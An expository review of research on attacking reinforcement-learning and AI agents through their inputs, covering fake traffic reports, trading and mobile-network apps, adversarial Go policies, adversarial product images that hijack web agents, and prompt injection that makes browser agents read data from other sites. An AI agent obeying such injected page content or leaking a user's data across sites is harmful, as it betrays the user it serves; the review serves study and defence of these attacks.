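A traffic signal can require each message to carry a digital certificate proving that it comes from a registered sender. This keeps out senders without one and stops anyone from altering another car's message, but it doesn't prove that the message is true. Qu and colleagues assume that a car in the group has several valid certificates and uses each to pose as a separate car.

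Limiting every car to one certificate would defeat this trick. Qu and colleagues recommend strict certification but expect privacy concerns to make it difficult. A car that signs every message with the same certificate is easy to track around a city.

### One false queue

A feed may also deliver totals instead of data on individual cars, in which case an attacker may need only one certificate. Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, simulated a real four-way junction in Cologne. A reinforcement learning agent chooses every ten seconds which lanes get a green light. It receives 16 numbers, the queue length and the longest waiting time for each of eight lanes. The attacker controls the report for one of the four roads, for example through a compromised roadside unit, and can report twelve waiting cars in one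 signed message when there are only two.

The attacker sees only their own road and the signal's lights. They use what they see to train a surrogate model that predicts the signal's choice correctly 79 per cent of the time, then use the model to decide how many cars to invent. They can add cars to the two queues on their own road but can't remove any. The table gives average waiting times with up to ten invented cars per lane. The first column of times covers every vehicle in the simulation, and the other two cover only vehicles in the eight lanes.

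| Method | All vehicles | Attacker's road | Other three roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.3 s | 2.2 s | 3.2 s |
| Random number of invented cars | 9.8 s | 1.1 s | 9.2 s |
| Number chosen with the surrogate | 15.4 s | 1.7 s | 14.8 s |
| Always the maximum | 17.5 s | 2.1 s | 18.3 s |

Always reporting the maximum therefore does at least as much damage as the surrogate. In a separate comparison, an attacker with the signal's weights and the same limits caused an average wait of 17.0 seconds, hardly more than the 16.4 seconds with the surrogate. An attacker who changes camera pixels has to work out the direction of each change, but anyone can guess that a longer queue attracts more green time. An attacker with the weights who could change all 16 numbers in either direction caused an average wait of 56.4 seconds, but a participant can't make those changes.

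The attack gains little for a driver who only wants to get home sooner, and it makes more sense as sabotage. Always reporting the maximum saved the attacker's road a tenth of a second, and random invention, the best method in the table, saved about one second. The signal was already serving that road well.

The signal in these tests was also easier to attack than most. Saleh and colleagues trained five others in the same way, and ten invented cars per lane raised the average wait at those signals from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds. Even the attacked signals did better than one that changed at fixed times, where the average wait was 38.9 seconds. A city worried about false reports would therefore not necessarily gain by going back to fixed timing, although a better-tuned timetable might narrow the gap.

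Saleh and colleagues propose checking reports against physical limits, such as how fast a queue can grow. Invented cars should also be noticeable because they never leave. If a report still shows ten cars in each lane after the light has been green for half a minute, a sensor in the road could show whether the cars are there. Nobody has tested how much an attacker could still achieve by making the invented queue grow and shrink realistically.

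Neither team names a public junction where a traffic signal trained by reinforcement learning relies on reports from cars. Qu and colleagues cite Alibaba's City Brain, a traffic management system in more than 20 cities, as evidence that adaptive control is spreading, but they don't say that it uses reinforcement learning or reports from cars. They describe their scenario as one that may come true in the near future. Both experiments therefore warn of a risk in a possible design and don't show a weakness in today's traffic lights.

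### Orders that move a market

Sending a false traffic report is free, but an outsider who wants to change stock market data normally has to place an order, which someone may accept.

Trading programs read the order book, the exchange's public list of offers to buy and sell. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020) explains why an attacker can't add arbitrary perturbations to it. An attacker might offer to buy 1,000 shares at $20 to make demand look strong. Until they cancel the offer, it appears in every later snapshot of the book, whether or not it still helps the attack. If somebody sells them the shares, the perturbation disappears and the attacker has spent $20,000 on shares they may not want.

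Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023), in *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, tested such an attack in a simulated market. The three victims, all trained by reinforcement learning, were a simple agent, an agent that switched between three learned policies, and an agent from an industrial partner. Each observes 45 numbers. Forty describe the ten best offers on each side of the market, three are indicators that the program computes from past prices, and two are the victim's own cash and shares. The attacker can influence the first 43 by trading but can't edit any of them directly.

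The attacker is also a reinforcement learning agent, with a fixed amount of money. Its reward is

R = α(B + P − P̂) + |π(a|S) − π(â|Ŝ)|,

where B is its cash, P and P̂ are the value of its shares before and after its action, and α sets how much its own finances count. The last term measures how far the victim's output changes when the market moves from state S to the altered state Ŝ. The attacker thus learns to disturb the victim without ruining itself.

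On average across three market set-ups, the attack cut the simple agent's profits by 139 per cent, so the agent lost money. It cut the other two agents' profits by 94 and 86 per cent. The attacker spent less money than its victims.

Ataiefard and Hemmati call the attack gray-box because the attacker doesn't know the victim's code, weights or training method. But computing the last term of the reward requires running the victim on the market both with and without the attacker's order, and a rival firm wouldn't normally allow such queries. The attacker also sees the victim's decision at every step. Ataiefard and Hemmati say that many platforms publish traders' actions, but a list of completed trades wouldn't show when the program decided to hold its shares, or how close it came to selling them. A real attacker would probably have to practise on a surrogate, and the experiment doesn't show how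 much of the damage would carry over to the real victim.

### A malicious app in a mobile network

An attacker inside the system doesn't have to pay to change the data, but has to gain access first. Open RAN is a set of standards for a mobile network's base stations and the software that runs them. It lets an operator combine equipment from different companies and install third-party apps, each running on one of two controllers. Apps on the fast controller work in cycles of 10 milliseconds to 1 second, while those on the slow controller take more than a second and often minutes or hours.

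The apps on the fast controller share a database of network measurements. *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (Chiejina, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a shared data layer through which apps can read, write and modify the database's contents. An app that alters a measurement there changes what every other app observes.

#### The rules that have to fail

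Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, went through the security rules that stand in the way of such an attack:

| Rule | What it should prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Every app needs a certificate that the operator has signed | Unknown programs joining the controller | The operator approves an app with hidden harmful code, or someone forges or steals a certificate |
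| The controller checks that nobody has altered the app's files | Tampering between the vendor and the operator | The vendor, or a software library it uses, was already compromised |
| Each app's role determines which data it may read or change | An app altering data that it only needs to read | The operator grants too many permissions and doesn't review them |

An attacker must get past the first two rules to have an app on the controller. The app then needs permission to read the victim's input and decisions, and to change the input before the victim uses it. After that, there is often little to stop the app, because most controllers don't monitor what running apps do, according to Gajjar and colleagues.

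An attacker doesn't always need the third rule to fail. On the slow controller, an operator might install an app that collects and cleans up measurements for other apps. Such an app needs permission to change data, so a malicious version could falsify the measurements without breaking any access rule.

Gajjar and colleagues cite several large data breaches at telecommunications companies, and an audit that found passwords written into the code of a community-developed controller, as evidence that operators make mistakes. The breaches didn't involve Open RAN apps. They make it plausible that an operator would grant a permission carelessly, but they are weak evidence of how often a malicious app would get everything it needs.

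#### Hiding a jammer

The main target in Gajjar and colleagues' tests is a classifier that was not trained by reinforcement learning. It uses a spectrogram, a picture of a radio signal's strength at each frequency over time, to detect whether someone is jamming the network. If it detects jamming, the base station changes how it encodes data. Chiejina and colleagues note that the controller has access to spectrograms under only one way of dividing up the base station's work. Under another common arrangement, apps have to rely on summary figures such as data rates. Gajjar and colleagues also attacked a version of the classifier that uses such figures.

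The malicious app records the victim's inputs and visible decisions, trains several networks to reproduce those decisions, and keeps the best one. The most accurate clone, a large image network called DenseNet, made the same decision as the victim 99.6 per cent of the time. The attacker did not need access to the victim's weights or to send it any queries.

But DenseNet was too slow for the controller. It took 4 seconds to compute one perturbation, so 87.5 per cent of the spectrograms went through unaltered. MobileNet, a lighter network, took 1.4 seconds, and 64.5 per cent were unaltered. Gajjar and colleagues therefore switched to universal perturbations, which the app prepares in advance. The delay is partly due to their choice of clones. The victim is a small network with about 164,000 weights, and an attacker who used an equally small clone might be able to compute a fresh perturbation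 in time for each spectrogram.

The table shows how often the victim was still right when the app added a universal perturbation.

| Budget | Perturbation from the DenseNet clone | Perturbation from the MobileNet clone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| 0.2 | 89.2% | 92.7% |
| 0.3 | 74.5% | 84.7% |
| 0.5 | 37.3% | 59.8% |

If the values in a spectrogram run from 0 to 1, as seems likely, a budget of 0.5 is half the full range. Chiejina and colleagues gave their attacker the victim's weights, and it cut the accuracy of the same type of classifier from 98 per cent to zero with a budget of 0.1. Their work followed *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (Sapavath, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which reported a test on a simulated network and also gave the attacker the weights.

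Gajjar and colleagues then tried the attack on a working radio testbed, where a device sent data to a base station while a jammer interfered. Normally the classifier detected the jammer and the base station adapted. With the universal perturbation from the MobileNet clone, the classifier often failed to detect the jammer, so the base station kept its fixed encoding and the device's connection became slower and less reliable. Perturbations that the app computed separately for each spectrogram did less harm because many arrived too late.

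The attacker in this test needs a radio jammer as well as a malicious app, since the perturbation only hides existing interference. The main results lack a comparison with random noise, which might also have caused misclassifications with changes of up to half the range. An app with write access could instead overwrite the spectrogram with one from before the jamming began, which requires no clone.

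#### Switching off cells at rush hour

On the slow controller, the target was a power-saving app, also a classifier, that switches extra cells on or off according to how busy they and their neighbours are. Gajjar and colleagues trained and attacked it on 40 days of data from a real city network, recorded every 15 minutes. The attacker used a universal perturbation designed to produce one chosen decision, such as switching off both extra cells in an area.

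At a budget of 0.5, perturbations computed on the best clone produced the chosen decision in 69 per cent of attempts, compared with 79 per cent for those computed on the victim itself. At 0.2, the best clone's success rate was 38 per cent. In a commercial network emulator, a successful attack switched off two of six extra cells at a busy time. Their users moved to the cell that covered the whole area, and download speeds dropped sharply.

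Time is less of a problem here. Computing a separate perturbation for each input took about 3.6 seconds with the DenseNet clone, so an app could handle roughly 250 inputs in the 15 minutes between measurements. An attacker would need a universal perturbation only to attack a larger network.

The attacker may not need a clone. A power-saving app switches cells off when they look idle, so a malicious app could report low use during rush hour, much as an attacker at a junction could always report the longest queue. Gajjar and colleagues didn't test this attack.

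#### Apps that learned by reinforcement learning

Gajjar and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work, but other researchers have begun to study it. *Enhancing O-RAN Security* (2024) describes an attack on an app that uses reinforcement learning to decide which cell each phone connects to. The attacker tries to overload a few cells while others stay nearly empty. In one version, the attacker has compromised the app and changes its inputs directly, within a fixed limit. This attacker could probably change the app's decisions too, so the attack would be more interesting if it came from a separate app that could only write to the database.

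In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) also study reinforcement learning agents as victims, but the attack is a backdoor that a dishonest vendor plants during training. The app observes eight measurements, such as data rate and signal strength, over 20 time steps. It behaves normally until someone adds a trigger to these 160 numbers, and then it chooses an action that harms the connection. They tested this on recorded network data and cite an earlier demonstration of such a backdoor on a real testbed.

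Their defence uses the fact that network measurements usually rise and fall together. It learns the normal combinations from clean data and removes everything else before the data reaches the app. When the trigger consisted only of abnormal combinations, the defence fully restored the app's performance. It became less effective the more the trigger resembled ordinary changes in the network. For the same reason, the defence would not remove the false data in the simpler attack if the malicious app reported a believable drop in use across all cells.

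### Delays on the network path

Some attackers can influence a feed without sending records or getting into the database. When a computer sends a large file, a program called a congestion controller decides how much data to send before waiting for confirmation, based on how long confirmations take and how many packets get lost. A router or other device on the path can change these measurements by delaying or dropping packets, but it can't write values directly into the sender's memory.

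Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of interference against several controllers on an emulated network in *CCLab*. A reinforcement learning agent, trained against each controller, produced the interference. They intended this as a stress test and don't claim to model a real attacker. Two of the controllers, Orca and Canopy, were also trained by reinforcement learning, and the others follow rules that engineers wrote.

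In one test, this agent raises or lowers the shortest round-trip time that the sender has measured by up to 50 per cent. Orca's use of the available bandwidth fell from 81 to 74 per cent, and Canopy's from 94 to 92 per cent. Two hand-written controllers, BBR and Vegas, lost 15 and 11 percentage points.

A device on the path couldn't make most of these edits. Suppose the true shortest time is 20 milliseconds, so the agent can report anything from 10 to 30. The device could raise the measurement to 30 by delaying every packet by 10 milliseconds, but a single undelayed packet would bring it back to 20. Delaying packets could not lower the measurement to 10. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that editing the measurement would require access to the sender's software.

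In their other test, Chen and colleagues had the agent change the network's bandwidth, which a device carrying the traffic could do by slowing it down. The bandwidth varied between 1 and 96 megabits per second, with a limit on how abruptly it could change. For comparison, they also ran each controller on random bandwidth changes within the same limits.

| Controller | Learned by reinforcement learning | Bandwidth used, random changes | Bandwidth used, most harmful calculated changes |
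|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | Yes | 90% | 83% |
| Orca | Yes | 96% | 83% |
| Vegas | No | 65% | 48% |
| Illinois | No | 99% | 80% |
| Cubic | No | 95% | 76% |
| LP | No | 86% | 56% |

The learned controllers lost less than the hand-written ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the learned controllers reacting faster when bandwidth changes. LP's loss was large partly because engineers designed it to give way to other traffic at the first sign of congestion.

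The table probably overstates what the calculation adds, because the column for random changes is an average over ten patterns, while the last column shows the worst result from patterns that Chen and colleagues had already selected for doing the most harm. The worst of the ten random patterns would have been a fairer comparison. The researchers also kept the link's own delay fixed, so the experiment doesn't cover a device that only delays packets. An attacker who controls a device on the path could simply drop packets to slow a transfer down.

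## Games and computer screens

Researchers have tested most observation attacks on Atari games, where frames are easy to alter. The game runs in an emulator, a program that imitates the old console, usually on the same computer as the policy. The emulator outputs each frame as a table of numbers, and the attack adds δ to the table before the policy receives it. An attacker would have to break into that computer to do the same to someone else's agent.

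### From the game server to the policy

Observations take a longer path to an agent that plays online. A server keeps the true state of the game and sends each player the part that the rules let them see. The client, a program on the player's computer, draws this information as a frame. The agent either captures the frame and shrinks it, or reads the same information as a list of numbers. It then sends its moves back to the server, which checks them against the rules.

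| Attacker | What they can change in the victim's input | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Whatever their legal moves change | The server rejects illegal moves |
| Opponent with a modified client | The same, plus anything the server fails to check | The victim's own client draws the victim's frames |
| Someone on the victim's connection | The timing of updates, and their content if it is unprotected | Encryption and signatures |
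| Intruder on the victim's computer | Every pixel and every number | Very little |

Cheaters modify their own game client mainly to see more, such as opponents behind walls. This gives them read access but does not change what the victim sees. Some games let players choose an emblem or colours that everyone else sees, which would give an opponent write access to a few pixels of the victim's screen, like the printed sign beside the delivery robot's route.

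As with robots, an intruder on the victim's computer has little reason to compute a perturbation. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to an attack in which another team added two moves to a Go board before the program saw it. They argue that anyone who could force a program to play a particular move could simply make it resign.

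There seems to be no recorded pixel-level attack on a game agent in public use. The teams that attacked Atari agents were running those agents themselves.

### Opponents who only make legal moves

Gleave and colleagues tested how much harm an opponent can do just by moving. In one of their games, You Shall Not Pass, two simulated humanoid robots face each other, and the victim wins if it runs past its opponent to a finish line. The victims in these games had trained against older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps.

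The attacker doesn't have the victim's weights but can play against it without limit. Because the victim's policy πᵥ no longer changes, it becomes part of the attacker's environment:

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, aᵥ), with aᵥ ~ πᵥ(· | s).

Here T gives the next state from the current state *s*, the attacker's action *a* and the victim's action aᵥ, and T′ is the same rule from the attacker's side. The attacker then has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a reward for winning. Training the attacker took 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of what the victims had needed, and about eight hours on four processor cores. A physical robot making ten decisions a second would need 23 days of nonstop matches to take as many steps.

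The resulting adversary drops to the ground in a contorted pose and never stands up, and the runner falls over without being touched. The adversary won 86 per cent of its games, compared with 47 per cent for a normally trained opponent. Opponents that moved at random or didn't move at all won less than 1 per cent, so an unfamiliar sight alone was not enough to confuse the runner.

Gleave and colleagues then hid the opponent from the runner by replacing the opponent's position in the runner's observations with a fixed value from a typical start. The runner had lost 86 per cent of its games against the adversary, but now it won 99 per cent. Against the normal opponent, its losses rose from 47 to 78 per cent. The adversary had therefore been winning almost entirely through what the runner observed rather than by getting in its way.

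The method worked less well in other games. In a sumo match, where the adversary loses at once if it falls over, it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88 per cent of cases, one victim fell over trying to tackle it, but two others lost to it less often than to the best normal opponents.

Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate in You Shall Not Pass from 87 to about 10 per cent. The team then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first had. But it won by lying down and tripping the runner, so the extra training may have stopped the attack that worked through the runner's observations.

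In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022), the adversary cannot trip its victim. A simulated robot loads two boxes onto a cart while a person walks on the far side of a road that neither can cross. The robot observes the person's position but doesn't need it for the task. Lim and Soh trained five robots alongside a person who took random steps, then trained three adversaries to control the person against each robot. A robot can score almost 6 points, but against some adversaries the average score fell below zero, typically because the robot froze when the person stayed near a corner of the map.

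Some adversaries did as much harm to other robots as to the ones they were trained on. One robot's average score fell by about 6 points against an adversary trained on another robot. An attacker could therefore train an adversary on their own robot without ever querying the target.

The weakness came at least partly from narrow training. The robots had trained with a person who took random steps and mostly stayed near the starting point, so they had rarely seen anyone in the corners. When Lim and Soh trained robots with a person who kept walking in one direction for 5 to 15 steps at a time, every robot averaged at least 5.27 points against every adversary. It's harder for training to cover all the possibilities on a busy pavement, or in a game with more positions than any training run can visit.

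### Beating superhuman Go programs

The simulated wrestlers and runners were not especially skilled, so better agents might have been harder to fool. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the program improves on those suggestions by searching through possible continuations. The team measured the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before a move. They estimated that with 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

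The attacker can run any position through KataGo's network but doesn't use its weights. The adversary started with a random network and learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It also did this in matches, where it searched with 600 visits per move. If KataGo is to move in half of those positions, that is about 300 queries per adversary move. A Go player usually has seconds or minutes per move, while an Atari attacker has 16 milliseconds.

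An attacker needs a copy of the victim to make these queries, and KataGo is free to download. The download includes the weights, so limiting the attacker to queries is a more realistic model of attacks on programs that people can run but not inspect.

The team's first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, but only when KataGo searched very little. A simple rule against premature passing stopped it completely. The second adversary lures KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole group. Its win rates against KataGo without the passing rule were:

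| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, although 50 games are too few to tell the last two rows apart. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour even on a powerful home computer.

The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. Yet KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, which is a lot for a hobbyist.

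#### Transfer to other programs

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It still used KataGo's network to predict their replies, so its predictions were often wrong.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick from the adversary's games and did much better with it, without a computer's help. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, lists 14 wins in 15 games against a highly ranked KataGo program run by someone outside the team on the public server KGS. Pelrine also won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Others have since repeated the attack on several more programs.

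The KGS games come close to a black-box attack on a deployed agent, since Pelrine needed no weights, queries or special access during play. The preparation relied on queries to a copy. Limiting how often strangers can query a private program would make it harder to train an adversary against it, but wouldn't stop someone from learning the weakness on a public one.

#### How later defences fared

KataGo's developers began adding positions from the ring attack to its training in December 2022. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and brought its win rate back up to 47 per cent at 4,096 visits.

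Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was a training programme with nine rounds, in which an adversary and a defender took turns to improve. The other replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The team trained new adversaries against each defence:

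| Defended program | Its visits per move | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of training | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first row shows a new kind of trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't legally take one back. The other rows are variations on the ring. They look similar to a human player, but a defence against one version didn't reliably work against the next.

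The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 65 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits won only 27 per cent at 65,536, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, another page on the project's website. The adversary that won 81 per cent against the nine-round defender at 512 visits won 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing. Finding enough different attacks to train on took 18 times as much computing as the defender's own training.

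### How a move differs from a perturbation

Like the pedestrian who blocks the delivery robot, an opponent changes the true state and leaves the observation accurate:

sₜ₊₁ ~ T(sₜ, a, aᵥ), and the victim observes o(sₜ₊₁) with δ = 0.

KataGo receives an accurate board position but evaluates it incorrectly. Since nobody has tampered with the data, neither signed messages nor a filter that removes small perturbations would help.

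An opponent also has far fewer options. A Go board has 361 points, so the attacker can put a stone in at most 361 places each turn, and KataGo replies before the attacker plays again. A stone stays on the board until somebody captures it. A budget ε makes no sense here, since a point is either empty or occupied.

Legal moves can also win a game without confusing the other player, so a high win rate doesn't by itself show an attack through observations. Gleave and colleagues settled this question by hiding the opponent from the victim, but a Go program can't play without seeing its opponent's stones. In Go, the evidence is that amateurs beat the adversary and that KataGo stays very confident of winning while it is losing.

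### Agents that read web pages

Some newer agents use a computer much as a person does. A language model that can also process images receives a screenshot and a request such as "buy me a desk lamp", then chooses what to click or type. After training these models on text and images, developers often train them further by reinforcement learning.

Strangers supply much of what an agent sees when it browses the web. A shop's product page contains photos and descriptions from sellers, and many sites carry advertisements or users' posts. Anyone who can publish one of these can control part of the agent's input without touching the user's computer. The attacker can spend days preparing an image, which then stays on the page until an agent visits.

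*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual limit ε on the size of the change, but lets the attacker change only the pixels that show the attacker's picture, about a seventh of the screen in its tests. This describes the attacker's access much better for a screen than for a street, because a screenshot adds no shadows, blur or change of perspective, although resizing and compression still alter the picture. Someone who uploads a picture can set its pixels to anything, so ε is the attacker's own choice, and a small ε only keeps the picture looking normal.

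The attacker usually can't see the user's request or the rest of the screen. In Aichberger and colleagues' tests, an image prepared for a single screenshot never worked on a different one, but images prepared for many requests and screen layouts at once worked on new combinations at least 75 per cent of the time. Like universal perturbations in Atari, these images can work on inputs the attacker hasn't seen.

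### Altered pixels

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive recent test. The attacker controls one picture on a web page, such as a product photo, and wants the agent to choose that product. They can't change the page's code, the user's request or the agent, but they have full access beforehand to the agent's software and its model's weights. They can change each pixel value by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

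The test covered 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a practice shop. Han and colleagues kept only tasks in which the agent normally finished the job and chose an item other than the attacker's. With the altered picture in place, the agent clicked on the attacker's item in 91.9 per cent of cases on average, compared with 17.4 per cent for the best earlier method. They followed the tasks to the end with one of the agents, which chose the attacker's item in 90.0 per cent of cases and completed the purchase or booking in 86.9 per cent. The attack worked least well on home-service sites, where the pictures were often smaller.

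The team swapped in the altered pictures in their own browser rather than uploading them, so the pictures skipped whatever processing a real site applies to uploads. When the team compressed the pictures as ordinary JPEG files, the success rate fell to 75.2 per cent.

Han and colleagues tested random noise only as a defence. Noise of up to 16 steps on every product picture cut the agent's accuracy on unattacked pages from 100 to 58.5 per cent. Random noise can therefore spoil many of the agent's choices, at least if it covers all the products. But it wouldn't direct customers to a particular seller, which is what this attacker wants.

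These attacks depend on having the right weights. Han and colleagues' pictures still worked 81 to 94 per cent of the time on close relatives of the model they were prepared for, but only 4.5 to 23.8 per cent of the time on models from other families. Aichberger and colleagues prepared one image for three related models, and it failed on a fourth from the same series. Their attack had to make the model write a whole short program, whereas Han and colleagues only had to change which item the model clicked on.

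An outsider who doesn't know which model a shopper's agent uses is therefore in a much weaker position than the 91.9 per cent suggests. The developers of the leading commercial models don't publish the weights, and Han and colleagues tested small open models that are well behind today's best. *MIRAGE* (2026), which presents a similar attack, defends assuming full access by arguing that people increasingly run open models on their own computers, but concedes that the attack's transfer to unknown models is "inherently limited".

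Aichberger and colleagues point out that the attacker doesn't need to hit any particular person. If hundreds of millions of people used such agents, a success rate of one in a million would still affect hundreds of them. But this assumes that the image works on at least some of the models in use.

#### From the model's output to a real effect

*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured where such attacks fail. Its altered picture is meant to make an agent run a harmful command during an ordinary task. The researchers tested five agents on pages they controlled, and prepared a separate picture for each agent using the weights of that agent's model.

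| Stage | Share of 600 trials |
|---|---|
| The model produced the attacker's text | 84.5% |
| The agent's software accepted it as the intended action | 47.0% |
| The computer changed as the attacker intended | 20.3% |

The attack's success rate ranged from zero to 55.8 per cent, depending on the agent. One model produced the attacker's text every time, but its agent never carried out the attack. Running a command takes several correct steps in a row, while Han and colleagues' agents were about to click on a product anyway.

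Random patches did not reliably produce the attacker's text, so the calculation mattered. Position also mattered in a separate check, where the picture worked in 11 of 12 trials at its planned place on the page and in none of 96 trials at eight places around it. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by preparing their pictures for many positions.

An attacker without access to the model's weights may do better with ordinary-looking content. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) describes adding normal, harmless icons to screenshots to make agents click in the wrong place. The method works without the weights, and icons chosen this way misled models from eight families. The attacker would still need a way to put an icon in the right part of someone else's screen, and a seller who controls only one product photo can't do that.

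### Readable instructions

A publisher can also use prompt injection, which means putting text on a page that tells the agent to do something its user didn't ask for. The model receives this text together with the user's request and may fail to distinguish them. Unlike with a pixel perturbation, the model reads the input correctly, and its mistake is to obey it. The attacker doesn't need the model's weights or a surrogate model, and the same sentence can work on many models. But a filter or a person can also read the text and may catch the attack.

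One of the attacks Han and colleagues tested for comparison was a text injection, which succeeded in only 5 to 10 per cent of cases. They used one fixed style of message on small models, so the result is weak evidence of what a persistent attacker could achieve by trying different wordings.

OpenAI's own figures for a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, appeared in October 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model scored 99.99 per cent for robustness against direct injections and 97.13 per cent against indirect ones, which arrive in outside content such as web pages. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, almost 3 in 100 indirect attacks succeeded. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and a company's test set may be easier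 or harder than the attacks people devise.

Unlike a perturbed Atari frame, a successful injection can give an attacker access to data beyond the page that carries it. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but an agent may have access to every site where its user is logged in. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes tests of seven AI browsers at the University of Washington. In four of them, instructions on one page could make the agent read data from another site. Someone who controls a few lines of a forum post could use this to read a user's email.

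Browser extensions, small programs that users add to their browsers, give an attacker access more like that of the intruder on a game player's computer. Ofonagoro (2026), in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, reports that malicious extensions could manipulate AI agents in several browsers, including Chrome and Edge. The user must first install the extension, so this attack requires more than publishing a page.
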